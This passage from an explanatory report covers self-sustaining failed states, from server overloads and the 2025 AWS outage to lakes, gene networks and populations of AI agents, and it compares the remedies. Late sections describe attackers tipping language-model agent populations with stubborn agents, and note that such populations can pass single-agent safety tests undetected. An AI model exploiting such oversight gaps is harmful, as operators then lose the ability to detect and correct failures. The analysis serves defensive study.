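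Alvaro and colleagues proved that a full queue in their model is certain to drain eventually, even if nobody reduces demand. The failed state is therefore metastable in the physicists' sense rather than absorbing, but draining can take a very long time. They calculated that a model of two linked servers, inspired by an industrial service, takes about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour.

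In the single-server model, the expected recovery time rose steeply once the queue could hold more than about 75 requests, even though a longer queue may seem to give a service more room to absorb a surge. The normal and full-queue states coexisted only over a narrow range of demand, from about 9 to 10.5 requests a second. Below that range the server always returned to normal fairly quickly, and above it the full queue was the only stable state.

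The waiting times are estimates, because the researchers had to adjust the model's constants to match the simulation. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines such models with simulators and service emulators so that engineers can find the conditions under which a service is vulnerable before it fails.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

In October 2025, an outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes several successive failures, one of which closely matches the pattern of a metastable failure.

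At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, other systems could no longer find the database service DynamoDB because its address record had become empty. One of these systems manages the physical servers on which AWS's customers run their programs. It holds a temporary lease on each server and uses DynamoDB to keep the leases current. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and AWS could not start new customer programs on the servers whose leases had lapsed.

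Engineers restored the address record at 2:25 a.m. The management system then tried to renew its leases, but there were so many servers that attempts timed out before finishing, and it queued more attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and reports that the system could make no progress. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

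The trigger had therefore been gone for nearly two hours when the engineers found a remedy that worked. AWS does not use the term "metastable failure", but its account includes a trigger, a sustaining effect and recovery through reduced load. Readers cannot tell from the account how long the collapse would have lasted without intervention.

The other failures in the outage were of different kinds. The address record became empty because two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other. This fault was closer to an absorbing state. It persisted without any feedback to sustain it because the automation could not repair the records, and an operator had to correct them by hand.

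Later that morning, a backlog of network updates delayed connections for newly started programs until 10:36 a.m., which looks more like slow recovery. The delays also made health checks on AWS's load balancers (systems that distribute traffic among servers) alternate between failing and passing. These changes overloaded the checking system, which then took working equipment out of service. This may have been another self-sustaining loop, but engineers interrupted it at 9:36 a.m., before the network delays ended, so nobody can tell whether it would have continued without them.

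### Why these outages end

The longest outage in Huang and colleagues' survey lasted only about three days, although the models allow much longer ones. Outages are shorter in practice mainly because an operator can cut the load. It takes years to reduce the phosphorus reaching a lake, but a service can start refusing requests within minutes, and most clients can try again later. The operator can also restart machines to clear their queues, which changes the state directly.

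Recovery depends on the operator having controls that still work during the failure. Huang and colleagues note that engineers sometimes cannot fix a trigger quickly because the repair relies on the overloaded system. In one incident, restarted servers could catch up on missed work only if the others had spare capacity. In October 2025, AWS engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

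## Feedbacks that could hold an AI agent population in a failed state

Feedbacks other than conformity and retries could hold a population of AI agents in a failed state, and some would be harder for an operator to interrupt. Shedding load or restarting a machine can end an overload, but neither will correct a false entry in a shared record or restore a skill that people have lost.

### Claims that agents meet more than once

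Agents that work together may keep a shared record, such as notes that all of them can read and add to. If one agent enters a false claim, others may accept it and repeat it in their own entries. An agent that finds the claim in two entries may treat the second as confirmation of the first, even though both come from the same mistake.

Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2019), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, give a general model of spreading with this kind of reinforcement. Let x be the share of agents that hold the claim, and measure time in units of how long an agent holds it on average before dropping it. In a well-mixed population,

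dx/dt = −x + λx(1 − x) + κx²(1 − x).

The first term represents agents dropping the claim. The second represents simple spreading, where λ is the number of agents that one holder convinces by itself when hardly anyone else holds it. The third represents reinforcement, with strength κ, and contains x² because an agent has to meet two holders.

Without reinforcement, this is the earlier model of a disease that leaves no immunity, with λ in the place of R0, so a claim with λ = 0.8 would die out. With κ = 2.5, the share of holders stops changing when

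1 = (1 − x)(0.8 + 2.5x),

which gives x = 0.15 and x = 0.53. The claim still dies out if 10% of agents hold it. If 20% hold it, it grows to 53% and stays there, even if whatever first brought it to 20% has gone.

The share of agents holding the claim also shows hysteresis if λ changes, for instance because someone rewords the claim to be more convincing. With κ = 2.5, the share jumps from zero to 60% when λ rises past 1, and returns to zero only when λ falls below 2√κ − κ, or 0.66. These two thresholds differ only if κ is greater than 1. If κ is greater than 4, a widespread claim can persist even when λ is zero, meaning that no agent would believe it from a single source. The three ranges of κ (below 1, between 1 and 4, and above 4) correspond to the three kinds of lake.

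At λ = 0.8, the claim would disappear after a fairly small change, either if agents dropped it 9% faster or if κ fell from 2.5 to below 2.09. An operator might lower κ that far by making agents count entries with a common origin only once. In a small group, waiting may also work. The barrier between 53% and 15% is about 0.022 per agent, which multiplies the expected wait by only 3 for 50 agents but by about 50,000 for 500.

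A slowly changing record makes recovery harder. Suppose agents read only the record, 53% of its entries repeat the claim, and new entries replace old ones much more slowly than agents change their beliefs. If the operator restarts every agent with an empty memory, the agents read the record and 53% of them soon believe the claim again. The operator would have to correct the record until well under 15% of its entries repeated the claim.

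Iacopini and colleagues supported the model with simulations of contagion, some of them on networks built from recorded face-to-face contacts. The values 0.8 and 2.5 are illustrative and were not measured in language models. An experimenter could estimate them by showing individual agents the same claim in one entry and then in two. If the second entry has less effect than the first because agents recognise the repetition, the feedback may be too weak to create a second stable state.

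### Agents that change their surroundings

Agents can also alter the environment that they and others later act in. *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that can either gather wild plants or grow a more rewarding crop. Each agent starts with random behaviour and learns separately, by trial and error, which actions bring it the most reward; none of them is a language model.

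In the basic set-up, four agents move around a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The crop is rare at first because a worthless weed outcompetes it. Agents can help the crop by pulling out the weed, sowing seeds and carrying water, which all take effort now and bring benefits in later seasons. One episode lasts 1,024 steps, or about 25 years, each with one summer and one winter. A run consists of a million episodes.

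Farming appeared only when wild plants grew slowly and the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. In the example where it appeared, the discount factor was 0.999 per step, so a reward one year (40 steps) away counted for 96% as much as an immediate one. The agents then moved around less, gathered few wild plants and watered the crop heavily.

To test whether the change would reverse, the researchers reduced the growth of wild plants during training and then restored it. The agents began by gathering and switched to farming when wild plants became scarce. They were still farming when the plants had returned to their original abundance.

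Hamon and colleagues attribute this lock-in to feedbacks between population size, changes to the environment and the abundance of the crop. But in this test the number of agents did not change and the program reset the field at the start of every episode, so only the agents' learned behaviour carried over. The lock-in probably occurs because agents that farm well keep being rewarded for it, and so rarely try gathering for long enough to become good at it again.

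A lag in learning could also produce some of this pattern. In the example with constant conditions, farming took about half a million episodes to become fully established, so agents might also need a long time to drift back. Changing the wild plants more slowly would help distinguish this lag from hysteresis.

The researchers also derived simple equations for the shares of farmers and gatherers, leaving out learning. In these equations, everyone ends up either farming or gathering, and a population of farmers returns to gathering only when wild plants grow faster than they did at the original switch. This shows that a loop through plants and payoffs can produce hysteresis. The equations drew on the simulation's results, so they help explain the simulation but do not independently confirm it.

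The agents stayed in farming, which was not a failed state. Hamon and colleagues report that farming could earn more than gathering even where wild plants are abundant, but that agents who start there hardly ever discover this. The gatherers were stuck in the poorer state until a spell of scarcity got them out.

In groups of more than about five agents, some ate the crop without tending it, and farming did not take hold. Farming spread again, in populations of up to 32, once the program copied agents that earned a lot and removed those that earned little. An operator who copies the best-scoring AI agents might entrench a habit, good or bad, in the same way.

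Replacing the farmers with untrained agents would probably restore gathering, since untrained agents gather where wild plants are abundant. This remedy depends on the field being reset. If software agents have rewritten shared code, their changes remain after the agents are replaced, so the operator would also have to restore the code.

### Models trained on the output of earlier models

Failures can pass from one generation of agents to the next through training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described a process they called *model collapse*, in which each model learns from text its predecessor wrote. Rare content disappears first, and the output becomes less and less varied.

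In the simplest case, models that learn from earlier models' output lose variety by chance alone, without positive feedback. Suppose that each model learns from 1,000 items drawn from the previous model's output and reproduces their frequencies exactly. A kind of item that makes up one in a thousand of the first model's output has a 37% chance of being missing from the first sample. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and so does every later model. The process ends in an absorbing state in which only one kind of item is left.

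Adding real data removes this absorbing state. If 100 of the 1,000 items in each generation come from the original source, a lost item has about a 10% chance of returning per generation. This works only if the source still exists and has not filled up with model output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models collapsed when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to them. The same arithmetic helps explain the difference. Variety can be measured as the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. If 1,000 new items replace the old ones each generation, variety falls on average by 0.1% per generation and halves in about 700 generations. If the new items are added to the old ones, the expected total loss never exceeds 0.07%, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data.

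Evidence for this feedback includes mathematics and experiments with language models. The evidence applies to developers who discard their earlier data, so it does not show that using some model output makes collapse unavoidable.

### The claim that "entropy collapse" is irreversible

Variety disappears faster if each generation also gives extra weight to its most likely outputs. *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025; preprint revised 2026) analyses this case with a model that chooses among N symbols. Each generation raises every symbol's probability to the power α, rescales the results to sum to 1, and then mixes in a share β of outside data spread evenly over the symbols. Values of α above 1 concentrate probability on the most likely symbols and correspond to a sampling temperature of 1/α.

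They prove that an even spread is stable against small changes when α is below 1/(1 − β). With 50 symbols and β = 0.003, the threshold is 1.003. Above it, variety falls abruptly from 50 symbols to the equivalent of about 3. They conclude that the collapse comes without warning and is irreversible, and that adding outside data afterwards does not help.

Their equation produces an abrupt collapse with hysteresis, but it does not support those conclusions. Solving it shows that the collapsed state exists only when α is above about 1.0013, so both states are stable only between 1.0013 and 1.0030. If the operator stops sharpening the output, so that α = 1, the even spread is the only stable state. Recovery then needs no other intervention, but it is slow, because the distance from an even spread halves only every 231 generations.

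More outside data would also end the collapse. At a temperature of 0.9, a 10% share of outside data is enough to keep the even spread stable, but after a collapse, ordinary hysteresis means the share has to rise to about 21% before the collapsed state disappears.

The paper's claim that there is no warning conflicts with its proof of the threshold. The proof implies that each generation multiplies a small disturbance by α(1 − β), which approaches 1 at the threshold. With β = 0.003, a disturbance halves in about 6 generations at α = 0.9, but takes about 690 at α = 1.002. Disturbances therefore fade more slowly near the threshold, an effect called critical slowing down, although most of the slowing happens very close to it.

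Truong and Truong also trained a small neural network repeatedly on its own output, using a vocabulary of 50 symbols and 92 combinations of settings. The network collapsed at values of α about 15% higher than predicted. They found two stable states only between 97% and 100% of the threshold. The experiment is evidence of an abrupt loss of variety and a narrow range of hysteresis in one very small network, but it doesn't show that large language models would collapse permanently. Real text is also far from evenly spread over a vocabulary.

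### People who can no longer do without AI

An AI system that performs badly may also stay in use because the people who could replace it have lost the skill to do so. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who either work unaided or use AI. Those who work unaided earn an amount equal to their skill, which is between 0 and 1, and those who use AI earn a fixed amount b. Skill grows with unaided practice and decays with AI use. Each person occasionally looks at someone else's choice and is more likely to copy it if that person earns more.

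The feedback comes from people comparing themselves with others. As more people rely on AI, a larger share of those working without it have only recently stopped using it. They have little skill and earn little, so fewer people copy them. Full AI use and no AI use are both absorbing states, because nobody who made the other choice is left to copy.

A few people trying the other choice could still start a change. Experts adopt AI only if b is greater than 1, the amount that an expert earns. Going back is harder because a lone person who gives up AI starts with no skill, regains it gradually and may return to AI before anyone follows. Lambiotte shows that unaided work spreads only if this person's average skill over the whole time without AI is greater than b.

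That average depends on how fast people relearn compared with how often they change their minds. It is 0.32 with the standard settings, so both states are stable when b is between 0.32 and 1. At b = 0.6, a population that relies entirely on AI earns 40% less than a population of experts but does not recover.

Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster skill decay does not change that threshold, but it makes it easier for a population to become dependent. At b = 0.6 and with skills adjusted to current habits, the tipping point is 71% AI users when skills decay slowly and 48% when they decay four times as fast.

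The outcome depends on who holds the skill, as well as on the share of AI users and the average skill. In simulations with 70% AI users and the same average skill, some populations ended with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it. Skill held by people who still worked unaided counted about three times as much towards a return to unaided work as the same amount held by AI users, because AI users kept losing theirs.

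A temporary advantage of AI can have a lasting effect. Lambiotte let people choose at random 2% of the time, which removes the absorbing states, and then temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. After 15 units of time at 1.2, all 20 simulated populations went back to mostly unaided work. After 17 units, all 20 still relied on AI when the simulations ended, 400 units later. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

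Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, reaches a similar result without imitation. The state is an organisation's capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, z, which exploratory work builds up and routine work wears down:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

Here s is the amount of exploratory work, η and ρ are the rates of growth and decay, and γ determines how much existing capacity helps to build more. AI that supplies finished answers lowers s. If γ is greater than 1, an organisation with little capacity gains little from practice, and zero capacity becomes a second stable state.

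In Battu's example, with γ = 2, the organisation without AI has a stable capacity of 95% and a basin boundary at 4.6%. Full AI use lowers s from 0.85 to 0.25, which removes the stable state at 95%. Capacity then falls below 4.6% in about 5 units of time, where one unit is the time unused capacity takes to shrink to 37% of its initial level. If the organisation then stops using AI, capacity still declines to zero.

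Exploratory work alone, with s = 1, would rebuild any remaining capacity. But recovering from 1% to the boundary would take about 20 units, compared with 7 units for the whole decline to 1%. Both models therefore support training and protected practice over simply reducing AI use. An AI system that prompts people to explore would raise s and strengthen the high state.

Neither model has been tested against field data. Lambiotte cites a study that reported that experienced endoscopists lost skill after routine AI assistance, which supports one link in the loop but doesn't show that a second stable state exists. Lambiotte also summarises three other models from 2026 that produce tipping points or lasting dependence, but their agreement adds little evidence because they start from similar assumptions. Battu notes that the threshold requires γ to be greater than 1, and that recovery is smooth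 if γ is less than 1. In Lambiotte's model, the range with two stable states shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 in one setting when skilled people also benefited more from AI.

### Types of agent that support one another

The mix of agents might also reinforce itself. Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, imagines a system that creates and removes language-model agents of several types, such as perception and reasoning agents. A type grows when one more agent of that type adds more value than it consumes. If two types make each other more productive, growth in one should encourage growth in the other, so the system might settle on different mixes depending on where it started.

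Garnier claims to prove that two such mixes can coexist but only sketches the proof, and the numerical examples do not follow from the equations. The examples assume that the value of a type's output is w times the logarithm of that output. By Garnier's formula, an extra agent then adds wη/N in value, where N is the number of agents of that type and η measures how output grows with N. This amount does not depend on the other types, so if an agent costs c, each type has one stable size, wη/c, and only one mix is stable.

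In the two-type example, w is 0.5, c is 1, and η is 1.2 for one type and 0.8 for the other. The formula gives stable sizes of 0.6 and 0.4, but Garnier reports two equilibria, at about (2.1, 3.8) and (4.7, 1.9). A different measure of value might allow two stable mixes, but the paper does not show this. Garnier describes the work as purely theoretical and proposes temporarily changing the system's priorities to move it from one mix to another.

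### How strong the evidence is

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Conformity and retries would rank above the first row because experiments have shown bistability in both.

| Feedback | What holds the failure in place | Condition for a lasting failure | Evidence | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on model output | Variety missing from the data | Developers discard the original data | Experiments with language models, and mathematics | Original data from outside |
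| Learned behaviour in a changed environment | What the agents have learned, and the environment if nobody resets it | Not known exactly; farming needed far-sighted agents and a period of scarcity | Simulations of learning agents, and equations | New agents and a restored environment |
| Repeated claims in shared records | Agents' beliefs and the record | Reinforcement κ above 1, and enough holders to start with | Equations and simulated contagion | Correcting the record, and counting copies once |
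| Loss of human skill | People's skills | AI pays less than expert work but more than relearning does | Equations and simulations; field studies only of the skill loss | Training and protected practice |
| Types of agent that support one another | The number of agents of each type | Not established | Equations that do not support their own examples | A temporary change of priorities, in theory |

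## Ways out of a bad stable state

An operator can try to end a failed state by reversing the driver, by pushing the system across the basin boundary with a pulse, or by weakening the feedback until the failed state no longer exists. For an overloaded service, shedding load reverses the driver, restarting machines to empty their queues is a pulse, and limiting retries weakens the feedback.

### The remedies compared on one lake

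A manager cannot restore the lake with a loss rate of b = 0.45 by cutting phosphorus inflow, however slowly. Even with no inflow, phosphorus stays at about 1.60, well above the basin boundary at 0.63.

If phosphorus inflow is zero, a manager can restore the lake by removing about 61% of its phosphorus in a single pulse. This moves the lake into the clear state's basin of attraction, where it loses the remaining phosphorus without further intervention.

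Weakening the feedback also works. At zero inflow, the turbid state exists only if b is 0.5 or less, so raising b from 0.45 by a little over 11% removes it. Mäler and colleagues suggested releasing certain fish, and removing phosphorus-rich mud should have a similar effect, because b rises when the maximum recycling falls. The change can be temporary. If b rises to 0.6 while the inflow is zero, phosphorus falls below 0.63 after about 8 units of time, and b can then return to 0.45.

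Few managers can cut the inflow to zero, and the size of the pulse depends on how much inflow remains:

| Inflow after the collapse | Phosphorus in the turbid state | Level it must fall below | Share to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 61% |
| 0.02 | 1.69 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 0.04 | 1.78 | 0.41 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.33 | 82% |
| 0.06 | 1.86 | no clear state exists | no removal is enough |

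Cutting the inflow cannot clear this lake by itself, but it is worth doing because it reduces the size of the pulse needed. While the inflow is above the collapse point of 0.054, a pulse has no lasting effect.

It may take years to find that out. Suppose a manager leaves the inflow at 0.06 and removes phosphorus until the level is 0.1. The lake has no clear state to settle in, but gains and losses almost balance at low levels, so the level rises slowly. If phosphorus stays in the water for a year on average, the level remains below 0.4 for about 14 years and reaches 1.0 after about 19. With an inflow of 0.10, the whole relapse takes about 5 years. A lake that is still clear ten years after treatment may therefore be relapsing.

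Reducing the inflow below 0.047 is enough to restore the lake with b = 0.55, but a deep temporary cut can be much quicker than a shallow permanent one. If the lake is turbid at an inflow of 0.06, cutting the inflow to 0.045 clears the water in about 59 years. Cutting it to zero brings phosphorus below 0.66, the basin boundary for an inflow of 0.06, in about 5 years. The farms could then return to an inflow of 0.06 and the lake would stay clear.

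### Turning back before the collapse is complete

Paige and colleagues say that preventing a collapse generally costs far less than recovering from one. Prevention can still succeed for a while after the driver has crossed the fold, but the further the driver goes, the less time there is. The b = 0.55 lake survives a rise in inflow from 0.06 to 0.09 for about 42 units of time, a rise to 0.10 for about 22, and a rise to 0.15 for just under 7.

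For small overshoots, the trade-off between size and duration follows a simple rule. Let μ be the amount by which the driver exceeds the fold, and y the distance of the state from the point where the good state disappears. Close to the fold,

dy/dt ≈ μ + κy²,

where κ describes how sharply the feedback curve bends there. The state moves slowly while μ and y are both small, which is what gives the operator time. If the driver rises and falls along a parabola, exceeding the fold by at most R and for a total time T, solving the equation shows that the system survives when

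R × T² < 4/κ.

In the lake with b = 0.55, κ is about 0.46, so the limit is about 8.7. An excess of 0.002 is safe for about 66 units of time, and an excess four times as large is safe for about half as long. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) gives the general result. In 2021 Paul Ritchie and colleagues applied similar reasoning to climate thresholds that warming might cross temporarily. A system that responds slowly, such as an ice sheet, tolerates a longer overshoot than one that responds quickly.

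The rule ignores noise, which can complete a crossing that the driver alone would not, so the safe time is shorter in practice. It also requires the operator to know where the fold is. An operator who locates it only by seeing the collapse speed up has already used most of the available time.

### Fish removal in lakes

The best-known pulse intervention in lake restoration is removing the fish that stir up the mud and eat the tiny animals that graze on algae. The water often clears, but where managers did not also cut nutrients, Davidson and colleagues reported relapses, typically within 5 to 10 years.

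There are at least three possible reasons for the relapses. The nutrient inflow may have been too high for a clear state to exist, as in the last row of the table. The removal may have been too small to push the lake across the boundary. Or these lakes may have only one stable state, as Davidson and colleagues believe, in which case clear water lasts only until the fish population recovers. The relapses alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be to remove fish from lakes with high and low nutrient inflows and watch them for several generations of fish. If the lakes with low inflow stayed clear after the fish had returned, while untreated lakes with the same inflow stayed turbid, that would be good evidence of a second stable state.

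Paige and colleagues recommend that restoration target the feedbacks directly, by disrupting those that maintain the degraded state or strengthening those that support the desired one. They add that restoration often requires both biological and physical measures. On a coral reef, for instance, planting young corals is a pulse, and rebuilding the stocks of grazing fish strengthens the feedback that lets corals survive. They also warn that losing species, or links between them, can erode the feedbacks that used to support the good state. Pushing the system back to its old condition may then fail even at the old driver value, because the old basin no longer exists.

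### Turning a population of agents

In the conformity model with β = 1.5 and a bias of h = 0.05, removing the stubborn agents leaves a tipped population at 9% support for the opinion the bias favours. With 50 agents, a pulse would have to change about 17 minds at once to lift support above the boundary at 42%. It would have to change more than that to make recovery likely, because a population that starts close to the boundary can end up in either stable state.

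Adding stubborn agents who support the first opinion is more efficient. In the tipping formula of De Marzo and colleagues, the bad state disappears when these supporters number 6.0% of the regular agents. Because of the bias, this is less than half the 14% of stubborn opponents needed to break the good state. For 50 regular agents, three stubborn supporters are right at the threshold and four are enough. Four would have to stay until each regular agent had replied about 14 times, and ten until each had replied about three times. They can then leave, and support for the first opinion rises to 94%.

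The hysteresis experiments of De Marzo and colleagues also support this remedy, because adding enough stubborn agents holding the other opinion moved tipped populations back.

Committed minorities can overturn conventions among people too. In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and co-workers, cited by De Marzo and colleagues, a minority of about 25% was enough. This is well above the 6% in the example, but there is no reason to expect the same threshold everywhere. In the naming game, the minority needed to overturn a convention in language-model groups ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the convention.

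Weakening conformity removes the bad state. At h = 0.05, it disappears once β falls below about 1.21, and below β = 1 it cannot exist whatever the bias. But agents who conform less also agree less in the good state. At β = 1, only about 75% of them support the first opinion, compared with 94% at β = 1.5. As in the lake, a temporary change is enough. If β stays at 1 until each agent has replied about nine times, support for the first opinion passes 42%, and it continues to 94% after β returns to 1.5.

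Nobody has shown how to set β to a chosen value. An operator could get much of the same effect by hiding the agents' opinions from one another for one round. If an agent that can't see the others' opinions answers as it would if they were evenly split, it picks the first opinion 54% of the time. Support would then land above the boundary in about 94% of attempts with 50 agents, and almost always with 500. In the smaller group, chance in later replies would undo some of these recoveries. The assumption about how agents answer needs testing, because De Marzo and colleagues measured bias only in agents that could see others' opinions. The method would fail if the agents' mistaken belief were stored in a shared record that they kept reading.

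### Reviving a failed network in two steps

*A complex network perspective on brain disease* (2025) points out that when a network fails because it has lost parts or links, restoring its structure may be necessary to restore its function, but is generally not sufficient. The paper also notes that many treatments are based on the idea of replacing what was lost.

A model of genes that activate one another shows why. Sanhedrai and Havlin (2022), in *Sustaining a network by controlling a fraction of nodes*, use it as their main example. Let x be the average activity of the genes and K the connectivity of the network, which combines the strength of the links with their number. Averaged over a well-connected network, the model is

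dx/dt = −x + Kx²/(1 + x²).

This is the lake equation with zero inflow and b = 1/K, except that the high state is the healthy one. An active state exists only if K is above 2. At K = 3, activity settles at 2.62 if it starts above the basin boundary of 0.38. If damage lowers K to 1.5, activity falls to zero. Restoring K to 3 makes an active state possible again, but activity stays at zero because no active genes remain to activate the others.

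Revival therefore takes two steps. The first is to repair the network until an active state exists again. This may not require replacing every lost part, since stronger links can make up for missing ones. The second is to restart the network by holding some nodes at high activity until the others follow. At K = 3, holding about 3% of the nodes, chosen at random, at an activity of 5 (roughly twice the normal level) removes the failed state. The operator can release these nodes once the rest of the network is active. Restarting without repair fails, just as removing phosphorus from a lake fails when the inflow is too high.

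Sanhedrai and Havlin note that under certain conditions a single node is enough. The held node activates its neighbours, which activate theirs, and so on. This requires links strong enough for the signal to survive each step. *Reviving networked multi-dimensional dynamical systems* (2025) lists restrictions on the method, including that the network must have few short loops and the control must be constant. The theory behind the method also describes each node by a single quantity and treats the network as infinitely large. Real networks often break these conditions, though the paper reports that the method was also valid in simulations on real network structures.

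### Keeping some nodes permanently active

Sanhedrai and Havlin mainly study what happens when the operator holds nodes active permanently. A working network that also has a stable failed state is at risk, because a large disturbance could push it into that state. Holding enough nodes active removes the failed state, so the network recovers from any disturbance without further intervention. In the gene model, the share of nodes required falls by about three quarters when connectivity doubles. If the operator holds more than about one node in nine, the network has only one stable state at every level of connectivity, and activity changes smoothly. With weaker control, which holds nodes at an activity of 1, the threshold is one in five. Their simulations of random networks with 10,000 nodes agreed well with the theory, and more closely when each node had more links.

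Stubborn agents who support the first opinion play the same role in the conformity model. If an operator keeps four of them permanently among 50 regular agents, an attacker needs ten stubborn agents instead of seven to tip the population. When the attackers leave, the population recovers without help instead of staying in the bad state, because four permanent agents are enough to remove that state. They would protect a wrong opinion in the same way, so they help only if the operator has chosen the right opinion to defend.

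### Dividing repairs between two networks

When two networks depend on each other, a repair crew has to decide how to divide its work between them. Majdandzic and colleagues looked for the smallest number of repairs that would make both networks in their model active again. They assumed that the crew can repair only internal faults and works fast enough that few repaired nodes fail again.

The outcome depends on how many repairs the crew makes in each network, not on their order. The best plan often calls for more repairs in one network than in the other. When both networks are badly damaged, the targets that take the fewest repairs to reach are two of the triple points, where one type of transition changes to another.

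Suppose that 30% of the nodes in each network have internal faults, with the constants used before (r = 0.6 and d = 0.15). If the crew repairs both networks equally, it has to reduce the share of faulty nodes to about 9.4% in each, which takes a total of 41 repairs if each network has 100 nodes. If it reduces the share to about 8.3% in one network and only 15.4% in the other, 36 repairs are enough. Once the first network is active, it causes fewer failures in the second, which can then recover with more faults still in place. The crew can favour either network, because the two triple points are equally far away. If one network starts with few faults, all the repairs should go to the other.

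If a crew takes this too far and mends every fault in one network but none in the other, it makes 30 repairs per 100 nodes, and the system moves to a state in which only the first network works.

### Landing in a third state

That half-recovered system illustrates a risk that is absent in the one-variable lake, where removing more phosphorus than necessary still leaves the water clear. When a system has more than two stable states, a shock large enough to push it out of the bad one may push it into another unwanted one. Liu and colleagues describe evidence from tree cover in Africa, Australia and South America for three stable states: forest, savanna and a treeless state. Clearing dense trees to bring back savanna could go too far and leave no trees. Likewise, agents that give up a false claim after a reset might settle on a different false claim if the question has more than two possible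 answers.

A system often cannot be moved directly to the good state. For example, a manager may be able to remove a species but not add one. Cornelius, Kath and Motter (2013), in *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics*, look for physically possible changes that put a network in the basin of a good state, so that its own dynamics then carry it to that state. They applied the method to cascading failures in a power grid and to the search for drug targets in a signalling network of human cancer. They suggest that many large failures happen because a network settles into a bad state even though a good one is available.

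Their method requires a model good enough to predict where each change would lead. Without one, an operator can apply the pulse in small steps and let the system settle between them. Small steps make the system less likely to jump past the intended state, but the effect of a step that falls short of the boundary will fade unless the operator holds the system there until the next step.

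## Whether the models fit agents that can be stopped and replaced

The operator of a population of AI agents can stop every agent, wipe its memory and run a new model in its place, whereas a lake manager cannot drain a turbid lake and start again with different water and fish. A population of agents could therefore have hysteresis and still do little lasting harm, as long as somebody restarts it.

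### An argument in five premises

The claim that a population of agents could fail irreversibly rests on roughly these premises:

1. The agents influence one another strongly enough to give the population two stable states.
2. The failed state survives when its cause has gone.
3. Chance will not end it within a time that matters.
4. Nobody resets every place that stores the failed state.
5. The agents' rules of behaviour stay the same for long enough.

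Together they imply a lasting failure, though a failure can also last without feedback. In the AWS outage, the address record stayed empty because the automation could not repair it.

Most evidence that agents influence one another this strongly comes from simulated groups. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls such simulations "an emerging but still unreliable methodology", because language-model agents behave inconsistently and with bias. Both flaws are serious when the agents stand in for people. In a study of the agents themselves, their biases are part of what the experimenter wants to measure, but inconsistency is still a problem because a change of prompt can move a population into or out of the range with two stable states.

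A harder objection is that different mechanisms can produce the same group behaviour. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a population whose members all contribute generously to a common pot. They may be imitating one another, acting on shared expectations, or hoping for favourable treatment in return. If every agent reaches the same answer on its own, the group agrees without feedback and has no second stable state. De Marzo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how an agent responds to each possible balance of opinion. No comparable measurement seems to exist for agents doing ordinary work.

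A failed state may also seem to outlast its cause only because part of the cause remains. For example, an operator who bans manipulative agents may leave their messages where other agents still read them. But De Marzo's stubborn agents left nothing in the prompt, and some populations still stayed tipped, so a failed state can outlast its cause for at least some questions.

A small group can escape the failed state by chance within minutes, but the calculated wait for a large group is millions of years. No AI model will stay in service that long, so the second figure means only that the failure will probably outlast the model.

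Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best reason to think someone would reset the system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, which would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". They add that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less critical work.

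Stopping and replacing agents works if somebody notices the failure. De Marzo and colleagues point out that each member of a tipped population still behaves well when questioned alone, so each would pass a safety test designed for single agents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a similar difficulty when they compare transport with social media. People can easily trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, but harm from recommendation algorithms is extremely hard to attribute, and regulators have been slow to act on it.

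How long a failure lasts may therefore depend mostly on how well people look for it. Suppose an operator inspects the population once a week and resets it after finding a fault. The failure lasts about two weeks on average if each inspection has a 50% chance of finding the fault, and nearly two years if the chance is 1%.

The last premise, that the agents' rules stay fixed, effectively holds during a collapse. A population can tip after each agent has replied about ten times, which could take seconds, and the rules may change only when the operator installs a new model. The premise looks weaker over longer periods because agents learn and developers release new models. A curve fitted to this year's model may be wrong for next year's, and Rocha and colleagues note that the founding work on bifurcations does not define adaptation well.

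### What a new model changes

In the earlier example, a population with conformity β = 1.5 and a bias of h = 0.05 towards the first opinion is stuck at 9% support for it. Suppose the operator replaces every agent with a new model but leaves the list of opinions unchanged. If the new model has a bias of 0.20, the failed state no longer exists and the population recovers. If the new model has the same bias but a conformity of 2, support drops to about 3%, the basin boundary rises from 42% to 45%, and the barrier to recovery by chance becomes about four times as high.

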